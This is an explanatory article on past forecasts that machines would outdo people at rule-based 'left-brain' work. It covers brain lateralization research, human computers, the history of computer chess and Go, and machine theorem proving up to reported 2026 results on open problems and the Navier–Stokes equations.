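# Forecasts that computers would outperform people at "left-brain" tasks, and how they fared

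## The claim, the brain science behind its name, and how to judge it

Since the 1950s, computer scientists, economists and popular writers have forecast that machines would overtake people at mental work that follows rules, such as calculating, proving theorems, playing chess or preparing accounts. Popular psychology places these abilities in the left half of the brain. The American writer Daniel Pink combined the two ideas in his March 2005 book *A Whole New Mind* and gave the forecast its best-known wording. In *Revenge of the Right Brain* (2007), a reprint of the magazine article he adapted from the book, he wrote that machines had already replaced human muscle and that technologies were now proving that "they can outperform human left brains."

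He used "left brains" to mean a set of abilities. In his account, the left hemisphere "handles sequence, literalness, and analysis," while the right handles context, emotional expression and synthesis. He argued that machines could do the first kind of work faster and more accurately than people with the highest IQs, so any job reducible to a set of rules was at risk. He advised his readers to cultivate artistry, empathy and an eye for the big picture instead.

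Pink called the brain a metaphor and acknowledged that people use both hemispheres for nearly everything. But he also thought the structure of the brain helped explain the economy of his day, so it matters how much of the neuroscience is correct.

### What the two hemispheres do

The link between the left hemisphere and speech has the firmest support. In *Gaussian Mixture Modeling of Hemispheric Lateralization for Language*, Mazoyer, Zago and colleagues (2014) scanned 297 healthy adults, about half of them left-handed, while they silently made up sentences about cartoons or recited the months of the year. Subtracting the brain activity during recitation from the activity during sentence-making leaves roughly what the brain adds when it builds a sentence. The left hemisphere dominated in 88 percent of right-handers and 78 percent of left-handers. Most of the rest showed no clear dominance.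 Strong right-hemisphere dominance appeared only among left-handers, in 7 percent of them.

The share of people with left-hemisphere language varies a little with the method. *A large-scale estimate on the relationship between language and motor lateralization* (Packheiser, Schmitz and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work that found it in about 90 to 95 percent of right-handers and 70 to 85 percent of left-handers. In the paper's own pooled sample, 1,554 people heard two syllables at once, one in each ear, and reported the one they heard best. The right ear had the advantage in 82.1 percent of them, a sign that the left hemisphere was dominant for language.

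Understanding words is less one-sided than producing them. The evidence comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibers between the hemispheres, as a last resort against severe epilepsy. Signals from the left half of the visual field go to the right hemisphere, which also controls the left hand, so an experimenter could show a word to only one hemisphere of these patients. Sperry's Nobel lecture, *Some effects of disconnecting the cerebral hemispheres* (1981), recalls tests he ran with Michael Gazzaniga in the early 1960s. They flashed a word to the left of where the patient was looking. The patient, who spoke with the left hemisphere, knew nothing of any word, yet could point to the matching object. The 2020 review *Split-Brain* describes a recorded demonstration in which the word "Texas" was flashed on the left to a patient known as Joe, who drew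 a cowboy hat with his left hand while his spoken comments showed no idea why.

Neurologists of the time believed that the right hemisphere could neither read nor follow speech. The belief was so strong that Joseph Bogen, one of the surgeons, took his name off the first papers on language. Critics objected that years of epilepsy might have shifted language to unusual parts of these few patients' brains. Sperry thought the older evidence was misleading, because damage to the left side of a connected brain could suppress abilities that the right side still had. The hemispheres of split-brain patients now seem less isolated from each other than they did then. According to *Visual integration across fixation*, a 2023 study of one split-brain patient, such patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in the visual field, and can respond in speech or with either hand.

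Pink's vocabulary comes from the same research. Sperry credited Jerre Levy with the proposal that the left hemisphere works analytically and in sequence and the right spatially and by synthesis. Sperry's examples of what the right hemisphere does better are reading faces, judging the size of a circle from a short arc, and telling musical chords apart, which are modest abilities compared with empathy and invention. In his patients, a feeling that began in one hemisphere soon spread to the other through the brain stem. Telling a story in words also relies heavily on the supposedly literal left hemisphere. Sperry himself warned that the left-right dichotomy was an idea "with which it is very easy to run wild."

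One popular extension of the idea is that individuals are left-brained or right-brained. Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013), in *An Evaluation of the Left-Brain vs. Right-Brain Hypothesis*, looked for such people in public brain scans, taken at rest, of 1,011 volunteers aged 7 to 29. They divided the gray matter into 7,266 regions, measured how strongly activity was correlated between each pair on the same side, and compared each pair with its mirror image in the other hemisphere. Some connections were reliably stronger on the left, many of them in language areas, and others on the right, many in areas that direct attention to the outside world.

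The scans undercut the idea that people have a dominant half of the brain. If some people were left-brained overall, a person with one strongly left-sided connection should tend to have others elsewhere in the hemisphere. Among the main left-sided connections, 144 of 630 pairs did vary together from person to person, but 141 of those pairs shared a brain region. Connections that did not share a region were nearly independent. The right hemisphere showed the same pattern. Nielsen and colleagues had no measurements of personality or thinking style, so they could not test whether logical people differ from artistic ones in some other way.

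*Hemispheric asymmetries in resting-state connectivity*, a 2025 study, found local differences between the two sides of the brain in two independent samples of 102 and 86 people. Overall, though, the sides are largely alike. *Interhemispheric co-alteration of brain homotopic regions* cites work that puts average connectivity at rest at more than 95 percent symmetric.

Both hemispheres contribute to arithmetic. In 1974 Sperry still considered it a left-brain task, and thought the right hemisphere could only do additions with sums below 20. *The brain lateralization and development of math functions* (Salillas, Benavides-Varela and Semenza, 2023) confirms that the left leads in most mathematical functions but finds that the right has its own role. The most telling evidence comes from brain tumor operations in which surgeons briefly disrupt a small area with an electric current while the patient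 does sums. With the right parietal lobe disrupted, patients tended to answer 8 × 3 with 32 or 16, which are wrong but are multiples of 8. With the left disrupted, they gave answers like 25, which is a multiple of neither number but is very close to the correct answer. The left hemisphere probably retrieves memorized products while the right estimates how big the answer should be.

"Left-brain," then, is a useful name for tasks that are sequential, rule-based, computational or literal in their use of language. "Right-brain" tasks are those that people say need synthesis, empathy, design, storytelling or a grasp of context. The labels don't identify where in the brain these tasks are done, and we can't use facts about the hemispheres to predict which tasks will be hard for a machine.

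### Shannon's version of 1961

Engineers had drawn a similar line four decades before Pink, without referring to hemispheres. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1961 panel discussion that included Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon said that computers could easily do "operations involving long sequential numerical calculations," but that other tasks, including pattern recognition, judgment and insight, were unusually difficult for them. He credited the observation to the previous speaker, John Pierce of Bell Labs.

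Shannon drew the line there because a computer can carry out any operation that somebody can describe exactly and in full detail. People can describe long division this way, but nobody could describe the brain, whose circuitry was largely unknown, so attempts to imitate thought had met with only "qualified success."

This argument is better than the one from anatomy, and it sorts some tasks differently. Shannon listed translation among the problems that might need a new type of computer, although language is the best-documented specialty of the left hemisphere. He was also describing only the computers of his day, which performed one small operation at a time. He could imagine a machine whose components had no describable function individually but worked together in large groups, much like later neural networks. Such a machine might deal naturally in "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities."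 Pink, by contrast, called the abilities on his safe list "fundamentally human attributes." If Shannon was right, the difficulty of these tasks depended on the kind of machine, and Pink's list could shrink when machines changed.

### Capability, adoption, displacement

A forecast that computers will "outperform" people can mean at least three things, which need not all come true. Capability means that a machine can do the task at a stated human level under test. Adoption means that people and firms use the machine for that task in their ordinary work. Displacement means that fewer people then earn a living by doing it. Pink's article switches between these meanings without saying so. He mentions the chess grandmaster Garry Kasparov, which is about capability, and online trading services, which is about adoption. His remark that stockbrokers who merely execute transactions "are history" is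 about displacement.

In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do." Writers often quote the line as an example of hype, and as a forecast of capability it was plainly wrong. But Muehlhauser points out that Simon did not expect such machines to leave people without work. In the same passage Simon cited comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, even if another could do it better. People would keep the jobs in which the machines' lead was smallest, which Simon expected to include work in rough surroundings and services that depend on meeting face to face.

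To score such a forecast, one needs a task, a level and a date. At the 1961 panel, Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly, and that "eventually" it could read handwriting faster too. Pierce replied, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Because Minsky had named a task and a level but no date, he could win the bet but never lose it. A forecast with a very wide range of dates is almost as hard to score. John McCarthy, who had argued on Minsky's side that day, told a reporter in 1977 that the breakthroughs AI needed would take "five to 500 years."

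The level of performance matters just as much, because decades may separate a program that beats a beginner at chess from one that beats the world champion. If a forecast names only a vague task, such as "thinking" or "analysis", the forecaster can later count almost any advance as fulfilling it.

By this standard, Pink's claim is only partly a forecast. It sets a demanding level of performance, but the task is very broad and the only date is "this century." The one prediction in his article with all three parts came from the consultancy Forrester Research, which forecast that one in nine American jobs in information technology would move overseas by 2010. The fair way to judge his claim about computers is to split the broad task into particular kinds of work and date what happened in each.

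### A finished case: the human computers

Calculation by hand is the purest left-brain task, and machines have replaced people at it. Until the 1940s a "computer" was usually a person, often one of a team, who worked through long calculations with printed tables and a desk calculator. During the Second World War the US Army employed nearly 200 women as computers to calculate the paths of artillery shells.

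Suppose someone in 1940 had forecast that by 1950 an electronic machine would calculate a shell's path faster than a trained person with a desk calculator. The forecast specifies a task, a level of performance and a date, and it would have come true about four years early. In February 1946 the Army unveiled ENIAC, an electronic computer that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania had built for it. Historians usually say that one trajectory took a skilled person about 20 hours and took ENIAC 30 seconds, making the machine 2,400 times as fast. That comparison excludes setup, which could take days for a new problem, so ENIAC's advantage was greatest when the same calculation was repeated many times, as it was for firing tables.

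Adoption took longer. The aeronautics laboratory at Langley, Virginia, which later became part of NASA, hired its first women computers in 1935 and still employed people to calculate after it acquired electronic machines in the 1950s. Before John Glenn orbited the Earth in February 1962, when ENIAC was sixteen years old, he asked that Katherine Johnson, a mathematician who had started at Langley as a computer, check by hand the figures from NASA's electronic computer.

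Displacement was even slower but eventually almost total, and by the 1970s hardly anyone made a living as a human computer. Some human computers continued their careers as programmers. The six women who first programmed ENIAC had all been human computers, and at Langley several women who had calculated by hand learned to program the machines that took over that work.

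## Chess: a ten-year forecast that took forty years

The imaginary forecast about artillery shells would have come true early, but a real forecast about chess, which specified its task, level and date just as clearly, came true thirty years late. Herbert Simon made it on 14 November 1957, in a banquet talk to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had written the talk with Allen Newell, his closest collaborator in early AI research, and they published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

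Their audience used mathematics and computers to schedule factories and manage stock. Simon and Newell called such problems well-structured, because one can state them in numbers and solve them by a known method. Most of an executive's important decisions are different. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, in their example, is searching for words. The talk's main claim was that computers could now begin to solve these ill-structured problems too, by means of heuristics, rules of thumb that narrow a search without guaranteeing the best answer. The economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces the passage in which Simon predicted that within ten years:

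1. a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
2. a digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
3. a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
4. most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

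Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few." One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and another, which he and Newell had written with a colleague, could prove theorems. A manufacturer's computer designed small electric motors from a customer's specifications. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music using what Simon believed was Palestrina's counterpoint, and a judge he trusted found the result interesting. One machine played a fair game of checkers. Simon claimed only that several computers knew the rudiments of chess.

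The prediction about psychology did not come true by its deadline and still has not. Newell nevertheless kept writing programs as theories of the mind until the end of his career, as Laird and Rosenbloom recount in *The Research of Allen Newell* (1992).

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months. His *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* began with mock advice to anyone who wanted to be honored as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and set out to answer each one.

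Chess headed the list because the first AI researchers expected great chess to reveal the principles behind all intelligent behavior, as Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled in a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes. If so, a program that beat the world champion would show how people think, and its methods would carry over to other work.

### How a program chooses a move

Feng-hsiung Hsu designed the chips for Deep Blue, the machine that eventually beat the champion, and explains the method in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999). Claude Shannon outlined the method in 1949, and programs still followed his design half a century later.

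Each move in chess allows a new set of replies, so the possible continuations branch like a tree. Lecture slides from the University of Washington give an average of about 35 legal moves per position and a game length of about 100 plies, or single moves by one side. That makes roughly 35<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>154</sup>, lines of play. If every atom in the universe had checked 100 million moves a second since the beginning of time, together they would have checked only about 10<sup>104</sup> moves.

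A program therefore looks a limited number of plies ahead and estimates how good each resulting position is. The formula for this estimate, the evaluation function, is itself a heuristic. Its result is usually in pawns, so +2 means the program is about two pawns ahead. The program then works backward from these estimates, assuming that its opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move that leaves it best off. This procedure is called minimax.

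Suppose the program has three possible moves, its opponent has three replies to each, and the program looks two plies ahead. It examines the moves in the order A, B, C.

| Program's move | After reply 1 | After reply 2 | After reply 3 | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +6 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −4 | not examined | not examined | −4 or lower |
| C | +4 | +2 | +5 | +2 |

Move A is worth +1 because a competent opponent will never allow the +6. The first reply to B leaves the program four pawns behind, so B is worth at most −4. That is worse than A, so the program drops B without examining the other two replies. Every reply to C leaves the program at least two pawns ahead, so it plays C.

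Skipping the rest of B is called alpha-beta pruning. It never changes the choice of move, and here it reduces the number of positions examined from nine to seven. The saving depends on the order in which the program considers the moves. If it had started with C, it would have examined only five positions, because it could have rejected A and B after one reply each. In the order B, A, C, it would have examined all nine. Hsu writes that with the best moves first, pruning lets a program search roughly twice as deep as plain minimax. John McCarthy first formulated the idea in 1956, according to *The historical development of computer chess and its impact on artificial intelligence*.

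Stopping at a fixed depth creates a different problem. If the last ply is the program's queen taking a pawn, the program counts itself a pawn ahead even if the opponent can take the queen next. Programs deal with this by following captures past the limit until the exchanges end. In an early test that Hsu cites, this extension was worth about four extra plies of ordinary search. It usually multiplies the number of positions searched by only two to four, while four full plies can multiply it by a thousand.

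### Imitation against speed

Shannon also distinguished type A programs, which search every line by brute force, from type B programs, which search only a few promising lines, as people do. Simon and Newell expected machines to succeed with the second approach, guided by a theory of heuristics that would also explain human thinking. The chess program they wrote with Cliff Shaw imitated grandmasters and took over an hour to make a move, according to a history of computer chess in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's.

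Hsu writes that programmers turned away from imitating human players in the late 1970s, when a program called Chess 4.5 showed that raw speed might achieve more. Belle, a machine that Bell Laboratories built only to play chess, reached national master level in the early 1980s. Hsu's own Deep Thought played at grandmaster level over 25 consecutive games in 1988. Human players had the most trouble with machines when time was short. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a blitz game with five minutes for each side, but none did so at regulation speed until 1988.

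IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997. It ran on 30 processors that controlled 480 custom chess chips, each able to examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. In practice the whole machine examined about 200 million a second, or close to 40 billion per move. It searched about 12 plies ahead along every line of play and up to about 40 along forcing lines, in which one side has little choice.

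Deep Blue needed chess knowledge as well as speed to beat Kasparov. He had beaten an earlier version in 1996. The score was level after four games, but by then he had found its weaknesses, and he won the last two easily. Hsu blamed gaps in the machine's knowledge of chess. For the rematch, his team gave knowledge priority over speed and made the weight of each positional feature adjustable so that they could correct faults between games. Deep Blue thus relied on many heuristics about what makes a position good, which partly supports Simon's view. But the engineers added them by hand to win games, and combined them with a search that no person could carry out.

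McCarthy was unimpressed by the victory. Moshe Vardi, who attended the first game, recalled in Communications of the ACM that McCarthy thought the field's fixation on winning tournaments had "come at scientific cost." The first researchers had hoped to learn from chess how people think, but little could be learned about that from Deep Blue.

### Levy's bet and Hofstadter's guess

*The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes McCarthy's own forecast, made in August 1968 at a party during an AI conference in Edinburgh. After losing a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that none would, and McCarthy and their host, Donald Michie, took half each. Other researchers joined later and brought the total to £1,250.

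Levy won in August 1978 against Chess 4.7, the strongest program of the day. The match was at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto, and the program ran on a large mainframe, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives the score as 3½ to 1½. In 1984 he beat another leading program, Cray Blitz, 4–0. Hsu considers Levy and Cray Blitz about equal in strength and credits the result to Levy's skill at exploiting typical computer weaknesses.

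His longer-range forecasts were worse. In a 1973 passage reproduced on the book-exchange site PaperBackSwap, Levy wrote that he would still win if the bet ran for another ten years. He was right about that too, since no program beat him in a match until Deep Thought did in 1989. But he doubted that a program would earn the title of International Master, one rank below grandmaster, before the end of the century, and he thought an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Deep Thought was already playing above International Master strength in 1988. Levy had based his doubts on "the lack of conceptual progress over more than two decades," but the progress that mattered turned out to be mostly in speed.

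Douglas Hofstadter went further in *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on minds and formal systems. He guessed that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. A program might one day do so, but it would have to be a general intelligence with moods like a person's, and it might refuse a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, judged in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written between Deep Blue's two matches, that events had disproved the guess. Deep Blue could beat almost anyone, yet it could not answer "What is checkmate?" Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game and working out where his opponent was weak, which no chess program could do. Davis added that this ability would remain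 immensely valuable even if the next program overcame it at chess. That may be so, but Hofstadter's guess was about chess, and the 1997 match settled it. Hofstadter later played down the result. In a profile excerpted by Longreads, he says, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" and argues that the machine reveals nothing about how Kasparov understands a chessboard.

Simon and Hofstadter both wrongly assumed that championship chess required something like human thought. Simon expected a computer champion soon because he believed that programs were close to thinking like people. Hofstadter believed that they were far from it, so he expected that no specialized chess program would become champion.

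According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, experts on a panel at a 1984 computing conference still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Deep Blue did so thirteen years later.

### Reading the date off a curve

Chess has an unusually good measure of skill. Players' Elo ratings rise and fall with their results, and the difference between two ratings predicts how the players will score against each other. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) explains that a player rated 100 points higher should score 64 percent of the game points, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. For a rating lead of D, the expected share is 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>).

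In the first edition of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), Russell and Norvig extended the curve and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997.

Anyone could have tried something similar in 1984, while the panel was disagreeing. In an article that year in Creative Computing (1984), Levy put the best programs of 1974 at just above 1600 on the scale of the US Chess Federation. Masters start at 2200, the level Belle reached in 1983, and Bobby Fischer had a rating of 2780 when he retired. The calculation has two steps:

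- Rate of progress: (2200 − 1600) / 9 years ≈ 67 points a year.
- Time left: (2780 − 2200) / 67 ≈ 8.7 years, which gives a date of about 1992.

This forecast is five years early. Lines through other pairs of ratings give other dates. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, starts his curve in *ROBOT* (Moravec, 1998) with a rating of about 800 in 1956. The line from there to 1600 in 1974 rises by 44 points a year and reaches Fischer's level in about 2001. The line from Belle in 1983 to Deep Thought's 2650 in 1988 rises by 90 points a year and reaches that level around 1990. Russell and Norvig must therefore have been somewhat lucky to hit the exact year, and the ratings are not perfectly comparable across sources. Even so, all three crude lines come within about seven years of the event. Simon was off by thirty years, and Hofstadter's forecast and Levy's science-fiction remark ruled the event out.

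An extrapolation also depends on the rating scale. Princeton CITP describes an alternative to Elo called ExpElo, which makes identical predictions about games but compares ratings by their ratio. If an ExpElo rating grows tenfold for every 400 Elo points, the programs of 1974 rate 10,000, Belle about 316,000 and Fischer about 8.9 million. A straight line through the 1974 programs' rating and Belle's reaches Fischer's in 2236.

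Elo was preferable because ratings rose in roughly a straight line. Each extra ply of search multiplies the computing required, and over much of this period it added a fairly similar number of Elo points, while computers got faster by a fairly steady multiple each year. Moravec credits the rise to a handful of good ideas and, above all, to a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. That increase is about 23 doublings, and ratings gained some 1,900 points, or roughly 80 per doubling. Forecasters could extend the curve without deciding whether programs understood chess, which is where the experts' intuitions had misled them.

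### Go

After Deep Blue's victory, attention moved to Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones. A typical Go position offers about 250 legal moves, and players can't judge who is ahead by anything as simple as counting pawns. Strong players often say that a move looks right without being able to explain why. In July 1997 *The New York Times* reported that the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, guessed a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at the game.

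It took nineteen years. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, at Go by four games to one. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that in about six months, programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating one of the greatest players. It also reports the researcher Katja Grace's finding that Go programs had been improving fairly gradually before that jump. Extrapolating from their ratings would probably have given too late a date for AlphaGo's win, but little in those ratings suggested that it would take a century.

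AlphaGo was good at judging which moves and positions were promising, and earlier Go programs were not. It used neural networks that DeepMind had trained first on human games and then on games the program played against itself. One network suggested moves, another estimated who was winning, and a tree search combined their outputs. This was close to the pattern-recognizing machine that Shannon had imagined in 1961.

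In 2017 DeepMind applied the same approach to chess. Its program AlphaZero, which had learned the game only by playing against itself, beat Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second. Sixty years after the talk in Pittsburgh, a selective program had won, as Simon would have hoped, but its rules of thumb came from self-play rather than from a theory of how people think.

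### Human chess after Deep Blue

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that Deep Blue could beat Kasparov in 1997 without being the stronger player overall, and estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to clearly superhuman play. Kasparov's successor as world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, drew a match with the program Deep Fritz in 2002 and lost one to it in 2006.

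Computers have since become much stronger than the best human players. A LessWrong post, *just how good are modern chess computers*, gives Stockfish 8 a rating of 3378 and notes that by 2016 no human had won a game against a top program in almost a decade. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. The two ratings are not on exactly the same scale, but if they were, Carlsen would expect to score about five points in a hundred games against Stockfish 8.

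People still play chess. Professionals use programs to prepare openings and check their analysis, and AI Impacts thinks that learning from programs has probably raised the ratings of the best human players. Carlsen's peak rating was 31 points above Kasparov's. Programs have also made cheating easy, since one running on a phone now plays better than the world champion, and organizers of major tournaments search players for devices.

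Chess programs therefore fully outperform people and are used almost universally, but they have displaced hardly any players. The few people who earn a living playing chess can do so because audiences and sponsors want to watch people compete, and stronger machines don't meet that demand. Human computers lacked this protection because the Army wanted only the results of their calculations.

### Simon's defense

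In September 1998 William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, e-mailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. Simon gave him the reference. He added that he regarded the four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

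Simon could reasonably defend his chess forecast. Deep Blue did beat the world champion, and although it never held the title, he had made an exception in case the rules barred computers from competing. He made the forecast publicly when chess programs could do little more than make legal moves. Bellman called it irresponsible, and well-informed people still doubted it in 1984.

The date is much harder to defend. Simon gave ten years, and the event took thirty-nine and a half. Even in 1974, seven years after his deadline, the best programs were rated about 1600, a level at which they could expect to score about one point in 900 games against Fischer.

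Simon's reasons held up only a little better. He expected a computer to become champion because he thought researchers were learning how people solve problems and could program machines to do the same. Deep Blue won mainly through search on a scale that was impossible in 1957, along with chess knowledge that its engineers had tuned by hand. Simon also claimed success for all four of his predictions, though the one about psychology had plainly failed.

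His defense works only if the ten-year deadline was incidental to the forecast, but he attached it to all four predictions. A listener in 1957 would have done well to believe him about whether machines would ever play the best chess in the world, but would have done better to listen to Bellman when deciding what to fund or study over the next decade.

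## Mathematical proof: from the Logic Theorist to the results of 2026

Herbert Simon's second prediction in 1957 was that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem." Everyone could see when a machine had beaten the world chess champion, but people can disagree about whether a theorem is important and how much of the discovery belongs to the machine. The events that arguably fulfil this prediction span fifty years.

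Proof looks like the most left-brain task. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so checking a proof written out in full takes no judgment. Finding a proof is harder, because the rules allow an enormous number of steps at each point and hardly any of them help. Machines could check proofs decades before they could find ones that mathematicians cared about.

### The Logic Theorist

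Simon had some grounds for optimism because he, Newell and Shaw had already written the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program. In January 1956, before the program ran on a computer, Simon gave his wife, his three children and some graduate students each a card describing one of its components. They carried out the program by hand by following the cards.

The theorems came from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started from the statement it had to prove and worked back toward something already known, using four methods:

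- Substitution: replace the letters in a known theorem so that it matches the target.
- Detachment: to prove B, find a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and try to prove A.
- Forward chaining: to prove "A implies C", find a known "A implies B" and try to prove "B implies C".
- Backward chaining: to prove "A implies C", find a known "B implies C" and try to prove "A implies B".

One of the first theorems in the chapter is "if p implies not-p, then not-p." The book has an axiom that "A or A" implies A. Replacing A with not-p gives "'not-p or not-p' implies not-p." The book also defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so "not-p or not-p" is another way to write "p implies not-p", which completes the proof. Most theorems took more than one substitution. Each of the other methods left a new statement to prove, so the search branched like the tree of moves in chess, and the program used heuristics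 to decide which branches to drop.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book's second chapter. One of its proofs was shorter than Whitehead and Russell's, and Russell was delighted when Simon showed it to him. The three men submitted the proof to the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* with the program as a co-author, and the journal rejected it. *The Logic Theorist and its children*, a page from Swarthmore College, attributes the rejection to the program being listed as a co-author. By other accounts, the editors saw little value in a new proof of an elementary theorem. The same objection means that the program did not fulfil the prediction, since the theorem was already decades old.

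As in chess, programs that calculated systematically soon beat programs that imitated human thinking. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that took a few minutes to prove all of the book's 200 or so theorems that involve only "and", "or", "not" and "implies". A mechanical procedure can settle any statement of this kind. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can settle every statement in mathematics, so Wang's approach could not simply be extended to the whole subject.

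### Maps and equations

The four-color theorem was the first famous result whose proof depended on a computer. It states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring countries differ. Francis Guthrie, a student, guessed this in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved it in 1976.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need five colors and considered the smallest of them. This map can't contain a country with exactly three neighbors, because one could shrink that country to a point and color the remaining, smaller map with four colors. When the country was restored, its neighbors would use at most three colors, leaving the fourth for it. Mathematicians call such an arrangement reducible. Appel and Haken listed nearly two thousand more complicated arrangements and showed that the smallest map needing five colors must contain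 at least one of them. A computer then verified that every arrangement on the list was reducible, so no map needs five colors.

The computation took more than a thousand hours and nobody could repeat it by hand, so some mathematicians would not accept the result as a proof. Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research removed most of the remaining doubt in 2005 with a formal proof, written so that a computer could check every step. The theorem was new and important, but people had guessed it and designed the proof, while the computer worked through the cases. People and computers divided the work the same way in Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the best way to stack spheres.

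A computer did much more of the work on a question that Herbert Robbins posed in 1933. Boolean algebra is the set of rules for combining "and", "or" and "not". Robbins asked whether all of them follow from just three equations. Two of these allow one to reorder and regroup statements joined by "or". The third is:

not( not(x or y) or not(x or not y) ) = x

The equation is true in ordinary logic, but nobody could show that it was strong enough to yield everything else. Alfred Tarski, one of the century's leading logicians, worked on the question and passed it to his students. In October 1996 EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, found a proof after about eight days. It combined equations to make new ones, simplified them, and discarded those that grew too long, until it reached its target.

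People helped here too, as Steve Winker had shown earlier that deriving one simpler condition would be enough, and EQP derived it. But nobody gave the program an outline of the proof, and the result was short enough for people to check by hand. EQP found a proof that able mathematicians had missed for sixty years. As a fulfilment of Simon's prediction, the result is weakest on importance, because few mathematicians outside a small area of logic needed the answer.

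### From contest problems to open ones

In July 2025, two large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text, reached the gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. OpenAI reports that its general-purpose model scored 35 of 42 points, and Google DeepMind's system got the same score. Both solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Thirty-five was the lowest score that earned gold, and five students got a perfect 42.

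Scores rose sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, a harder set of research-level problems that the research institute Epoch AI collected from professional mathematicians. The best model solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, scored 97.6 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch found many faulty problems and published a corrected set in between. The faults may have caused some correct answers to be marked wrong in 2025, but they can't explain most of a rise that large.

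Solving contest and benchmark problems could not fulfil Simon's prediction, because the people who set them already know the answers. AI systems began solving open problems in 2026. On 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been unsolved for at least a decade, each with a formal proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a technology company's commentary, OpenAI said the computing for all ten cost about $2,000. An AI solution to an 80-year-old problem of Paul Erdős had also made news.

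### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft and weather. For a fluid of constant density they are:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f  and  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring. The first two terms give the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid as it moves. The viscosity term evens out differences in velocity between neighboring parcels. The second equation means that as much fluid leaves any region as enters it.

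In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the Navier-Stokes equations always have solutions in a generalized sense. He could not tell whether a flow that starts smooth stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered a million dollars for the answer. Mathematicians can settle it either by proving that solutions are always smooth or by finding one case in which they are not, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

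The official statement of the problem offers four versions, and proving any one of them is enough. In versions A and B, a flow without outside force stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in space that repeats periodically (B). In C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, a flow can break down in the same two settings. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of C and D. In the theorem, a smooth force acts within a limited region on a fluid that starts at rest, and the fluid's speed becomes unbounded in a finite time while its total energy stays finite.

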